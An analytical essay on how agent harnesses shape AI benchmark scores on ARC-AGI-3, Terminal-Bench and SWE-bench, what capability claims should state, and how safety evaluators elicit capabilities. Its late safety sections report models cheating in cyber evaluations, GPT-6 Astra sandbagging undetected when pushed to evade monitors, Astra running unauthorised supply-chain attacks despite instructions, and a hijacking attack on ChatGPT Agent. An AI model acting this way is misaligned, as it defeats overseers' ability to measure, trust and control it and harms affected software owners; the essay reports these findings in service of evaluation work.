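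The Decoder's headline claim does not hold up, because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.16% from the semi-private ones. There is no reliable way to convert one score into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier, and Sol's results in the official harness fit that (13.3% on the public games, 7.8% on the semi-private ones). But ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as harder and says to expect higher scores on the semi-private set.

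### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's features for managing context, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

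| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Gap (points) | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
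| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The commonly cited scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best runs from each harness, and those runs used different levels of effort. At equal effort, the gap between harnesses ranges from 35.9 points (max effort) to 80.5 points (low effort). The differences within the Provider Adapter column are too small to interpret because ARC Prize runs each configuration only once.

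Reasoning effort strongly affected scores in the Standard harness but barely affected them in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness and 61.5 points above its Standard score at the same setting. That setting should leave little or no private reasoning to retain, so most of the 61.5-point gain probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game.

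Oddly, Astra also did twice as well in the Standard column with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. ARC Prize hasn't tested this explanation.

The Provider Adapter was cheaper in every row. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with it on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that it solved in both harnesses. Across all runs, Astra was about 3.66 times faster with the Provider Adapter.

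ARC Prize says these results measure two different things. One is how models from different companies compare when they all use the same minimal interface. The other is how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize still wants the Standard harness because it gives a consistent comparison, and because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

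The comparison argument is good, but the other argument conflicts with ARC Prize's own testing policy, which aims to give people and AI systems the same conditions. ARC Prize ran Astra with a code interpreter and warned that those results are not comparable with its human tests, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. But the human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, and a model can't if its harness discards its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter, which adds memory without adding a code interpreter, therefore looks closer to the human conditions.

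After the Astra tests, ARC Prize said it would report both scores on its leaderboard. Its testing policy from late November 2026 is slightly weaker. Under that version, ARC Prize "may" report results under the two conditions, separately and with clear labels, but doesn't promise two scores for every model. Tools remain off by default. The policy still limits every semi-private run to $10,000, although each of the twelve Astra runs cost more.

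### Comparing 99.9% with 7.8%

The scores that spread after the launch were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score used the Provider Adapter while Sol's used the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW published the same comparison in its launch coverage.

The 92.1-point difference has two parts:

- Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness accounts for 62.7 − 7.8 = 54.9 points.
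- Moving Astra from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter accounts for 99.9 − 62.7 = 37.2 points.

In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, an eightfold increase. Making the same comparison in the Provider Adapter would require Sol's score there on the semi-private games. The nearest published figure is 38.3%, from OpenAI's own test on the public games. That would put Astra about 60 points ahead, though the two scores come from different sets of games. Astra therefore appears to be a much better player than Sol in either harness, although the mismatched comparison overstated the improvement.

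TNW also reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for max effort and 99.9% for high effort. The difference between effort levels is small, but the revision shows how easily a company with several runs to choose from can change its headline number.

Customers who buy access to Astra can also buy the memory features used to score 99.9%, because, as TNW notes, any developer can call them through OpenAI's API. TNW's conclusion that an assembled system earned the score, while OpenAI sells a model, is therefore too simple. Customers can't use these features with another company's model, though, since only OpenAI can read the retained reasoning.

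### Opus 5 in other people's harnesses

Two outside teams using Claude Opus 5 report closing the gap, which should not be possible if a model needs its own developer's harness to do well.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Opus 5, using an open-source toolkit, completed every level. The harness writes each board and move to a log file and gives the model tools for searching files and running commands, so the model can look up earlier moves and write scripts to test its ideas about the rules. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts during the run. NVIDIA reports 100% for the same model in its own agent system, AVO.

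Both teams compare their results with a baseline of about 30%, but ARC Prize measured its 30.16% on the semi-private games. Strands Agents almost certainly used the public games, because its run covered 25 games, the size of the public set, and *Schema* (2026), a paper on another harness for the benchmark, notes that the other two sets are not available for general academic use. Strands Agents' post mentions no outside check. In late November 2026, neither its result nor NVIDIA's appeared on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where scores on the public games are self-reported. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also describes public-set results from commercial models as lacking "standardized verification".

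A perfect score on the public games is weak evidence by itself, because ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves. Strands Agents did nothing like that, but its code contains a runner written for these games, with the format of their moves in the instructions. Under Chollet's rule, the runner would probably keep it off the official leaderboard, even though the underlying toolkit is general.

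The improvement on the public games is still too large to dismiss. The Decoder reported that, as of ARC Prize's test of Opus 5, official runs of all models combined had solved only six of the 25 public games. With Strands Agents' harness, Opus 5 solved all 25. The size of the gain on unseen games is unknown because no one has published a verified run of either harness on the semi-private set.

### Memory, tools and training

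Models may have done worse in ARC-AGI-3's official harness simply because it gave them very little memory, and learning a game takes memory. The one-system view suggests a more complicated explanation, that a model does worse in an unfamiliar harness because its weights have adapted to a different one. OpenAI's two settings restore the memory and the training conditions at the same time, so we can't tell from them which mattered.

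In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating them. They designed the log-file method that Strands Agents used, and tested it on all 25 public games. They ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, so each model was in its developer's own harness. In the baseline, the agent could use the harness's usual tools and write its own notes. In the other version, the harness also recorded every action, plan and board in a file that the agent could search.

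Adding the complete, searchable log raised scores by 15.7 to 21.0 points, depending on the model. Both versions used the same native harness, so a better fit with training can't explain the gain. In further tests, scores rose as the agent got more powerful ways to search the log, while extra note-taking tools added little.

Fox and colleagues' highest figure, 97.4% for Fable 5, needs more caution because it counts the better of two runs, and scores differed widely between runs for most models. With one run per game and a limit of 500 moves, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% and Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4%. Both averages are still far above the 0.43% that ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports for GPT-5.5, although ARC Prize used the semi-private games and allowed no tools.

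The published code for the Strands Agents run creates a new agent each time the queue of planned moves runs out. Opus 5 therefore seems to have started each round without its private reasoning from the previous one, much as models did in the official harness. The model still had the log, its own scripts and any other files it had saved. Text files can evidently give a model much of the memory that retained reasoning would.

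Memory and tools alone are not enough for a high score, though. In May 2026, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, the personal-assistant harness, to play the public games. It could use memory and run code, but it scored 5.2%. The leaderboard entry doesn't list the model, so the low score could be due to a weaker model or a worse way of storing the history.

Training still matters in a broader sense. Fox and colleagues argue that their method works because searching files and writing scripts is natural for coding agents. Models learn much of that in post-training, and Opus 5 probably could not have used the log without that training. But these skills transfer to any harness with a command line, so the method depends on training "in an aggregate way", in Herbert Simon's phrase. This is much looser than the dependence on exact field names that Ronacher suspected in Claude's edit calls.

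Training with retained reasoning could also have lowered the Standard scores. A model trained this way has little need to write everything important in its visible replies, because it can usually see its earlier private reasoning. In a harness that keeps only visible notes, leaving information out would lower its score. This could explain part of the gap for OpenAI's models, and it would be an effect of joint training, but nobody has measured it on this benchmark.

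Neither of Astra's scores measures its weights alone. Astra scored 62.7% with only the notes it chose to write and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. Even before September, ARC Prize never measured weights alone, because it tested whatever a company served through its API, including any hidden tools the company ran. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up behind the API, as compaction and retained reasoning already have.

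Comparing checkpoints from before and after the model was trained with retained reasoning could show how much of the 36-point gap at max effort comes from that training, but only OpenAI has those checkpoints. If the earlier checkpoint gained just as much from the Provider Adapter, the harness was only supplying memory that any model would need.

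## What should a capability claim name?

A typical capability claim, "GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% on Terminal-Bench," leaves out the harness. Terminal-Bench lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the successor to the benchmark's original neutral harness. Either figure could be called the model's score, as could either of GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. People use "the model's score" to mean at least four different quantities.

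### Four scores for one model

Let y(m, h) be the average score of model m in harness h over many runs on the same tasks. Let h₀ be a neutral harness, hₘ the native harness of m, and H a set of tested harnesses.

| Score | Definition | Question it answers | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | y(m, h₀) | How do models compare when the software around them is the same? | Researchers who track progress in models |
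| Native | y(m, hₘ) | How well does the developer's own product work? | Customers choosing a product |
| Best found | the largest y(m, h) for h in H | How much has anyone got out of these weights? | Safety evaluators, and companies willing to build a harness |
| Average | Σₕ wₕ · y(m, h), with weights wₕ that add up to 1 | How well will the model do in a harness nobody has chosen yet? | Harness developers, and businesses that may switch harness |

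The model effect α, harness effect β and interaction γ from the crossed experiment show what goes into each comparison. Suppose model A has the native harness a, and model B has the native harness b. Leaving out noise, the difference between their scores is then:

- average over the same harnesses, equally weighted: α(A) − α(B)
- neutral: α(A) − α(B) + γ(A, h₀) − γ(B, h₀)
- native: α(A) − α(B) + β(a) − β(b) + γ(A, a) − γ(B, b)

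Only the average isolates the difference between the models, because each model's interactions add up to zero across the harnesses in H. A neutral harness cancels the harness effect, since both models use the same one, but it doesn't cancel differences in how well each model fits that harness. If A's developer trained A with a file-editing tool and h₀ doesn't have one, A loses more than B. The native comparison also includes differences in quality between the two companies' software. It is useful to a customer, who buys the whole product, but it doesn't show which company trained the better model.

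The best score found is a lower bound on what the weights can do, because somebody may write a better harness. But it tends to overstate how well the winning harness performs, because that harness probably won partly by luck. Suppose ten harnesses are equally good for a model and each measured score has a chance error of about 2 points. The highest of the ten will then be about 3 points above the true value on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

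An average depends on which harnesses are in H and how much weight each one gets. It can also be far from the model's score in every one of those harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B's *Harness-Bench* scores in OpenCode, Goose and Nanobot average 41.8, which is more than 7 points away from each of the three. Dividing by each model's best score, as Fit does, hides how high the scores were. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview had the highest average Fit across four harnesses. Its scores were therefore proportionally closest to its own best on average, but it may not have solved the most tasks.

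The choice of score can change the ranking. In mid-2026, Terminal-Bench's list for version 2.1 had native and neutral results for six models.

| Model | Native harness | Terminus 2 | Native minus neutral (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
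| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

GPT-5.5 is narrowly first in the native column and Claude Fable 5 is first in the neutral one, but each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so the order could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro changes more between the columns: it is last of the six in Google's own Gemini CLI but almost level with Claude Opus 4.8 in Terminus 2. Chance may explain part of its 8-point loss in Gemini CLI too, but quoting the native score makes the model look much weaker than the best score found for it.

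### Models or pairs?

SWE-bench ranks both models and whole systems on the same 500 tasks. Its Bash Only list, now the default, ranks models that all run in mini-SWE-agent. The full list, available from a menu, ranks whole systems, including some that make several attempts and review them. SWE-bench explains that its maintainers originally wanted to evaluate language models, and the Bash Only list returns to that purpose.

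Even this neutral harness has changed. According to SWE-bench, release 1.x of mini-SWE-agent extracts the model's next action from ordinary text, while 2.x uses formal tool calls. Release 1.x also sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero where the model allows it, and 2.x does not set it. SWE-bench warns that results from the two releases are not necessarily comparable and shows the release number beside each score.

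Willison (2026) notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that the leaderboard has another advantage, which is that its maintainers ran the models themselves, so the scores don't come from the companies that sell them. He puts the agent at about 9,000 lines of Python. The usual figure of 100 lines presumably covers only the core loop, so even a "minimal" harness has plenty of code that can change.

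Each row of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard names an agent and a model, the organisation behind each, and a date. It doesn't show the harness version, so a reader has to guess it from the date. The team had planned from the start for people to evaluate models as well as agents, and Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard* recommended Terminus to anyone who wanted to evaluate "a model, rather than an agent". Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) gives practical reasons for not using commercial agents to measure models. Some stop to ask the user for approval, and many run inside the test environment, where a broken installation can disable the agent.

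Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) also lists pairs of model and scaffold, with the dollar cost of each. Fair comparisons of models were hard to find when its team built it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on only two of its nine chosen benchmarks, earlier work had run four or more of its nine chosen models in the same scaffold.

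HAL's results for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of published research papers, show why a capability claim should name both the model and the harness. The HAL team first ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness called CORE-Agent, then switched to one that uses Claude Code. The model did so much better in the second harness that the team declared the benchmark solved. Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with Claude Code, or 95.5% after people corrected grading errors.

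HAL's list for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random sample of 50 bug-fixing tasks, similarly has two rows for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning. The model scored 72% with SWE-agent and 40% in the other row. Each figure comes from one run, but chance alone would rarely produce a 32-point gap on 50 tasks. HAL has since stopped adding new models.

Artificial Analysis ranks models in its Intelligence Index and agents in its Coding Agent Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that all the models run "under identical conditions", which for the test of office work include the company's own open-source harness, Stirrup. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* says, "Each public row is an agent variant, not a model." The same model and harness get a separate row for each reasoning setting, and each row is based on three attempts at 322 tasks.

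A row on that index can still include work by a second model. When a model or its provider refuses a task for safety reasons, some agents switch to a different model, often a weaker one, and Artificial Analysis scores the finished attempt like any other.

The neutral list has its own continuity problem. When Artificial Analysis updated the Intelligence Index in September 2026, it moved from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 4.0. It also replaced Terminus 2 with mini-SWE-agent, according to an announcement reposted by the newsletter The Code. If a model's Terminal-Bench score differs between the two editions, the published scores alone can't show how much of the difference came from the new tasks rather than the new harness.

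### Scores that belong to a system

Some claims are about a whole system. In May 2026, Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a set of research-level mathematics problems. Because the claim names the system, a reader is unlikely to mistake 48% for a Gemini model's score. To learn how much the software around the model contributed, the reader would also need the model's score in a simple harness.

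An older result has such a baseline. In late 2025, the company Poetiq scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles that came before the ARC-AGI-3 games. Poetiq's software ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop, which has the model propose a solution, checks it and uses the result to get a better one. ARC Prize (2025) gives 31% for Gemini 3 Pro without the loop, and 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, the top commercial model at the time. Later models have far surpassed all three scores.

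Poetiq's lead over Opus 4.5 was therefore 16.4 points, which has two parts:

54 − 37.6 = (54 − 31) − (37.6 − 31) = 23 − 6.6

Gemini 3 Pro started 6.6 points behind Opus 4.5, and the loop added 23 points. A headline saying that Gemini 3 Pro beat Opus 4.5 would have been wrong about the two models under the same conditions. The loop also raised Gemini 3 Pro's cost from $0.81 to about $30 per task, while Opus 4.5 cost $2.20.

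Poetiq also reported that the same loop lifted Opus 4.5 to a similar accuracy, for about $60 per task. If so, the gain came mostly from the harness, which can help more than one model, and is little evidence of a special fit between Gemini and the loop. ARC Prize sensibly verified the score and put it in a new category, "Model Refinements", apart from the commercial models.

### What it costs to name the agent

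Testing pairs multiplies the work. Ten models in ten harnesses, on 500 tasks with three runs each, come to

10 × 10 × 500 × 3 = 150,000 runs

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 per run. At that price, the 150,000 runs in the full table would cost about $276,000. One pass through HAL's 50-task sample of bug fixes cost from about $4 to $1,600 depending on the model, before any discount for repeated input. At those prices, the full table would cost from about $12,000 to $4.8 million. For comparison, the crossed study by Zhang and colleagues used 52,168 runs.

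A large laboratory could afford the middle figure once, but harnesses keep changing. Rerunning one updated harness with all ten models takes 15,000 runs and costs about $28,000. If that harness changes every week, the reruns cost about $1.4 million a year, and the model's name may stay the same throughout.

Testing each model only in its native harness and in one neutral harness is much cheaper, at about $55,000 for 20 pairings and 30,000 runs. Comparing the two scores would reveal a case like Gemini 3 Pro's, and the neutral scores would give a fairly steady comparison between models. The scores would be little help in predicting how a model does in a third harness, but most differences between mature harnesses are small, so I expect this to be enough for most public claims.

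### Names that stay while the agent changes

A harness can change a lot in three months. Between the April and July 2026 editions of the study by Barbaste and colleagues, Codex adopted Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks (scripts that run at set points in the loop) and added a tool for importing Claude Code sessions and settings. Three of the April edition's general observations needed substantial revision.

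OpenHands, an open-source harness, can now run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI inside itself, so the name "OpenHands" alone no longer identifies the software that built the model's contexts.

The model's name is not a reliable label either. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the weights behind an address without notice. Resellers such as OpenRouter could by default serve different quantizations of a model (versions with less precise weights) under one name. An agent may also use several models. Guo and colleagues allow the model part of an agent to be a set of models, with the harness choosing among them for planning, coding or checking. A claim about such an agent has to name every model in the set.

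Outsiders can't pin or copy the parts of an agent that run on a company's servers. OpenAI's encrypted compaction is one example. Another arose when Artificial Analysis compared harnesses using GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model that it normally serves on its own machines. Cognition's Devin CLI ran the model on Cognition's hosting instead. Epoch AI's *terminal bench* adds that some agents set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator can't see or correct. Evaluators can record the date they tested such an agent, but they can't guarantee that anyone will be able to run the same agent again.

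Much of the harness code is public. Of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied, Claude Code was the only one they had to read from a circulated snapshot of the source. Anyone can read the code for a given release of Codex, Gemini CLI or OpenCode. But that doesn't help much if the person reporting a score doesn't say which release they used.

Companies follow no common rule when they announce results. Vals AI, which runs independent tests, says developers report SWE-bench results by different methods because the benchmark evaluates a model and its harness together. Vals AI uses a minimal harness with only a command line to keep its own comparisons fair. Someone who reads two launch announcements side by side may be comparing a native score with a neutral one, as happened with the ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

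### The least a claim should state

A claim about an agent should state at least five things:

- **Model version.** This means the exact checkpoint and who served it, because a product name can cover several sets of weights. If a fallback model did some of the work, the claim should name it.
- **Harness version.** The release number is enough for open software. For a closed product, the date of the run is the best substitute.
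- **Settings.** Reasoning effort, retained reasoning and compaction can matter a great deal, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show.
- **Tools.** Internet access needs a mention of its own, because an agent may find the published answer online. Artificial Analysis allows it in one of its coding tests and rules it out in its test of office work.
- **Budget.** This covers limits on tokens, steps, time and money, and the number of attempts. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, a model gets 2 million tokens of new input and output per task and 20 million tokens of repeated input, and must hand in its work once it passes either limit.

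A capability claim should also give the benchmark's version number. Artificial Analysis went through eight versions of its Coding Agent Index between May and November 2026, and replaced or upgraded its tasks in several of them.

A capability claim can name only the model, but it then covers many harnesses and needs evidence from more than one. "GPT-5.5 scores about 80% on Terminal-Bench 2.1" would be fair if both of the model's scores appeared beside it. The leaderboard supports a narrower claim, that GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex CLI on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in May 2026. Someone repeating the test would also need to know the Codex release and the reasoning effort.

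## Should safety evaluations test the model or the agent?

A customer can often rely on a score from one harness, because they know which product they are buying. Safety evaluators have a harder job, because someone who wants to misuse a model can pick any harness or write a new one. Evaluators therefore have to answer two separate questions.

Safety evaluations can address two questions. The first is what anyone could do with the model. A developer asks this before releasing weights, and a government asks it when it wants to know whether hacking has become easier. To answer it, evaluators need the best harness an outsider could build, so the result describes the model across many harnesses. The second is what a particular product will do. A company asks this before it gives Codex access to its code, and evaluators need to test the agent as shipped, with its prompts, permissions and monitoring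 turned on.

Safety tests of a model and of the agent built on it can give different results that are both correct. Suppose a model can break into computer networks, but its native harness blocks all network access. Tests of the agent will show no break-ins. Tests of the model will show that it can break in, and only that result helps predict what a criminal could do with the model in another harness.

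### Why one harness gives only a lower bound

Elicitation is the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give, through prompts, tools, harness or fine-tuning. Let H be all the harnesses that a certain kind of outsider could build and afford to run. The capability of model m in that outsider's hands is

K(m) = the largest y(m, h) for h in H

This is the "best found" score, except that H now includes harnesses nobody has written yet. Testers try only a few of the harnesses in H, so apart from luck, the best score they see can't be higher than K(m). Testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous by finding one harness in which it does so, but if it fails in every harness they try, they have learned only that those harnesses weren't enough.

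Zheng and colleagues first linked OpenClaw to their bug-fixing tests with a bare connection, which hid almost three-quarters of what GLM 5.1 could do on those tests. A similar mistake could hide as much of a model's ability in a hacking test.

A token limit has a similar effect. The stopping rule T is part of the harness, and most tests end a run after a fixed number of tokens. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the effect of this limit. In AISI's suite of short hacking exercises, about 8% of the tasks were solved only by agents with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated the longest task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

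Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed token limit most underestimates the abilities of the models that concern evaluators most. On some tests, extra tokens eventually stop helping. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. This is evidence that the budget was large enough, though a better harness might still raise the score.

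Cheating and sandbagging can both make the lower bound unreliable. Cheating lets a model score above its real ability, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Sandbagging is when a model underperforms on purpose, which a better harness does little to correct. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but AISI had no evidence of them trying it on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors.

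The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI described these results as minimum capabilities and expected that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or human help could improve them. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that made the task easier. Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The results are a lower bound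 on what the models can do in that simulation, but they may overstate what the same models would do to a well-defended company.

### How evaluators try to raise the bound

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad survey of ways outsiders could cheaply improve a finished model. It defines a "post-training enhancement" as anything that improves a model after its initial training, and sorts the techniques into tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning.

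To compare such different techniques, they translated each gain into training compute. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the enhancement. Then estimate C′, the compute it would take to train a model that reached the same score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is

CEG = C′ / C

One example from Davidson and colleagues is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of facts and mathematics, it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning was therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, but used about 0.1% of the original training compute. An agent scaffold called LATS was worth more than a 10-fold increase on a programming test, but each use cost about 80 times as much as a plain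 answer. Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated were above 5-fold.

These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and a gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't imply the same gain on other tasks. Their policy conclusion depends only on the broad pattern. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but many can afford to improve one, possibly in ways its developer didn't foresee. They therefore suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one that evaluators consider dangerous.

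Joint training could shrink the buffer that evaluators need, because a developer that trains a model with good tools has already made some of the improvements outsiders would have made. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides some evidence of this. On SWE-bench in late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the success rate by almost 40% over the best model in a minimal scaffold. The gap had narrowed by 2025, although AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark was running out of hard tasks or scaffold developers were lagging behind new models. The large gains from memory and tools on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 suggest that evaluators shouldn't drop the buffer yet.

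To get closer to the ceiling, AISI offered a bounty for new agent scaffolds in November 2024 and published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. It now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. But Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit of a test in April 2026, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. In its 2025 report, AISI admitted that it often couldn't fine-tune the models it tested and didn't always build special scaffolds for them. Weak elicitation can also distort comparisons. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that its tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it hadn't tuned them for the evaluations.

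Developers vary more. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation, using the rule in the EU's code of practice as the standard. The table shows part of the comparison. A "helpful-only" model is a version the developer trained without the usual refusals.

| Developer and model | Extra compute or attempts | Scaffolding | Helpful-only model |
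|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in hacking tests; five attempts in a virology test | Context resets and automatic summaries in a hacking test | In tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts at hacking challenges | Used "where relevant", with no list of tests | Used "where relevant", with no list of tests |
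| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests | Hacking, machine-learning research and deception tests | Not listed |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A model that solves a challenge 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72% chance of solving it at least once in twelve independent attempts. For misuse, the 72% is the better measure whenever an attacker can easily try again.

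The comparison covers only what developers disclosed, so the five companies in the last row may have done elicitation without reporting it. Without that disclosure, outsiders couldn't tell whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak test. All five had also released the weights of some of their models, which anyone can keep improving.

### Where the safeguards sit

To know what a product will do, evaluators have to know which part of it stops harmful actions. In an early 2026 interview with Turing Post, Michael Bolin, who leads the open-source Codex project, separated security from safety. The harness handles security by running the model's commands in a sandbox that limits, for example, which folders they can read or change. The sandbox uses different software on macOS, Linux and Windows. By safety, Bolin means deciding whether a command is appropriate. He says this happens in the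 model and on OpenAI's servers, while the harness is "following orders in a certain sense".

If a programmer copies Codex's code but runs it with another company's model instead of OpenAI's, Bolin says, safety is "a little more up in the air".

In Codex's Auto-review feature, a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and can block them, so the harness relies on a model's judgement as well as fixed rules. The table shows what happens to each kind of safeguard when the model runs outside its native harness.

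| Safeguard | Where it sits | Someone calls the model from another harness | The developer releases the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Weights | Remains, though it may work less well in unfamiliar contexts | Remains until someone trains it away |
| Instructions to ask before acting | Harness prompt | Lost unless the new harness has its own | Lost unless the new harness has its own |
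| Sandbox, permissions and Auto-review | Harness | Lost unless the new harness has its own | Lost unless the new harness has its own |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Developer's servers | Remains | Lost |

Some flaws exist only in the finished product. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked the public release of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time. A test of the model's weights could not have found these vulnerabilities, because they were in the software around the model.

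### Selling access and releasing weights

A good safety result for an agent is weak evidence that the same model is safe elsewhere, because the test covers only one harness and each wider form of access adds options for misuse. Codex users get the harness that OpenAI wrote. OpenAI's API customers can copy that harness, since its code is public, or use any other. Someone who holds a model's weights can also fine-tune the model and run it without the developer's classifiers. Adding options can't lower the highest score among them, so K(m) can't fall as access widens.

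Refusals are the only safeguard in the table that remains in the weights, and people can remove the safeguards of open models quickly and cheaply, according to AISI's 2025 report. A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous ability to unlock. AISI tested this in October 2026 on open-weight protein models and found that it was effective but may not withstand fine-tuning. An evaluation before a weight release therefore has to include fine-tuned versions of the model, and testing the developer's own app can't replace that.

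This will matter more if open-weight models catch up. AISI thinks hacking abilities comparable to those it saw in Zero Energy may appear in open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If that happens, nobody could rely on a company's servers to block an attack.

### A configuration that nobody ships

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attack software it had no permission to touch. AISI ran the tests entirely in simulation and turned off the cyber classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

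The 29.2% figure estimates how often Astra does this in AISI's harness when one outer layer of protection is missing. It is not the rate in ChatGPT or Codex, where the standard safeguards are on. Nor does it measure maximum capability, since AISI counted what the model did without being asked.

It is useful to know how the models behave without the classifiers because the classifiers may fail. Suppose they caught a hypothetical 99% of such attacks. Under the test's conditions, about 0.3% of Astra's runs would still end in an attack, nearly five times Sol's rate with the same classifiers. Testing only the protected product would require thousands of runs to detect that difference.

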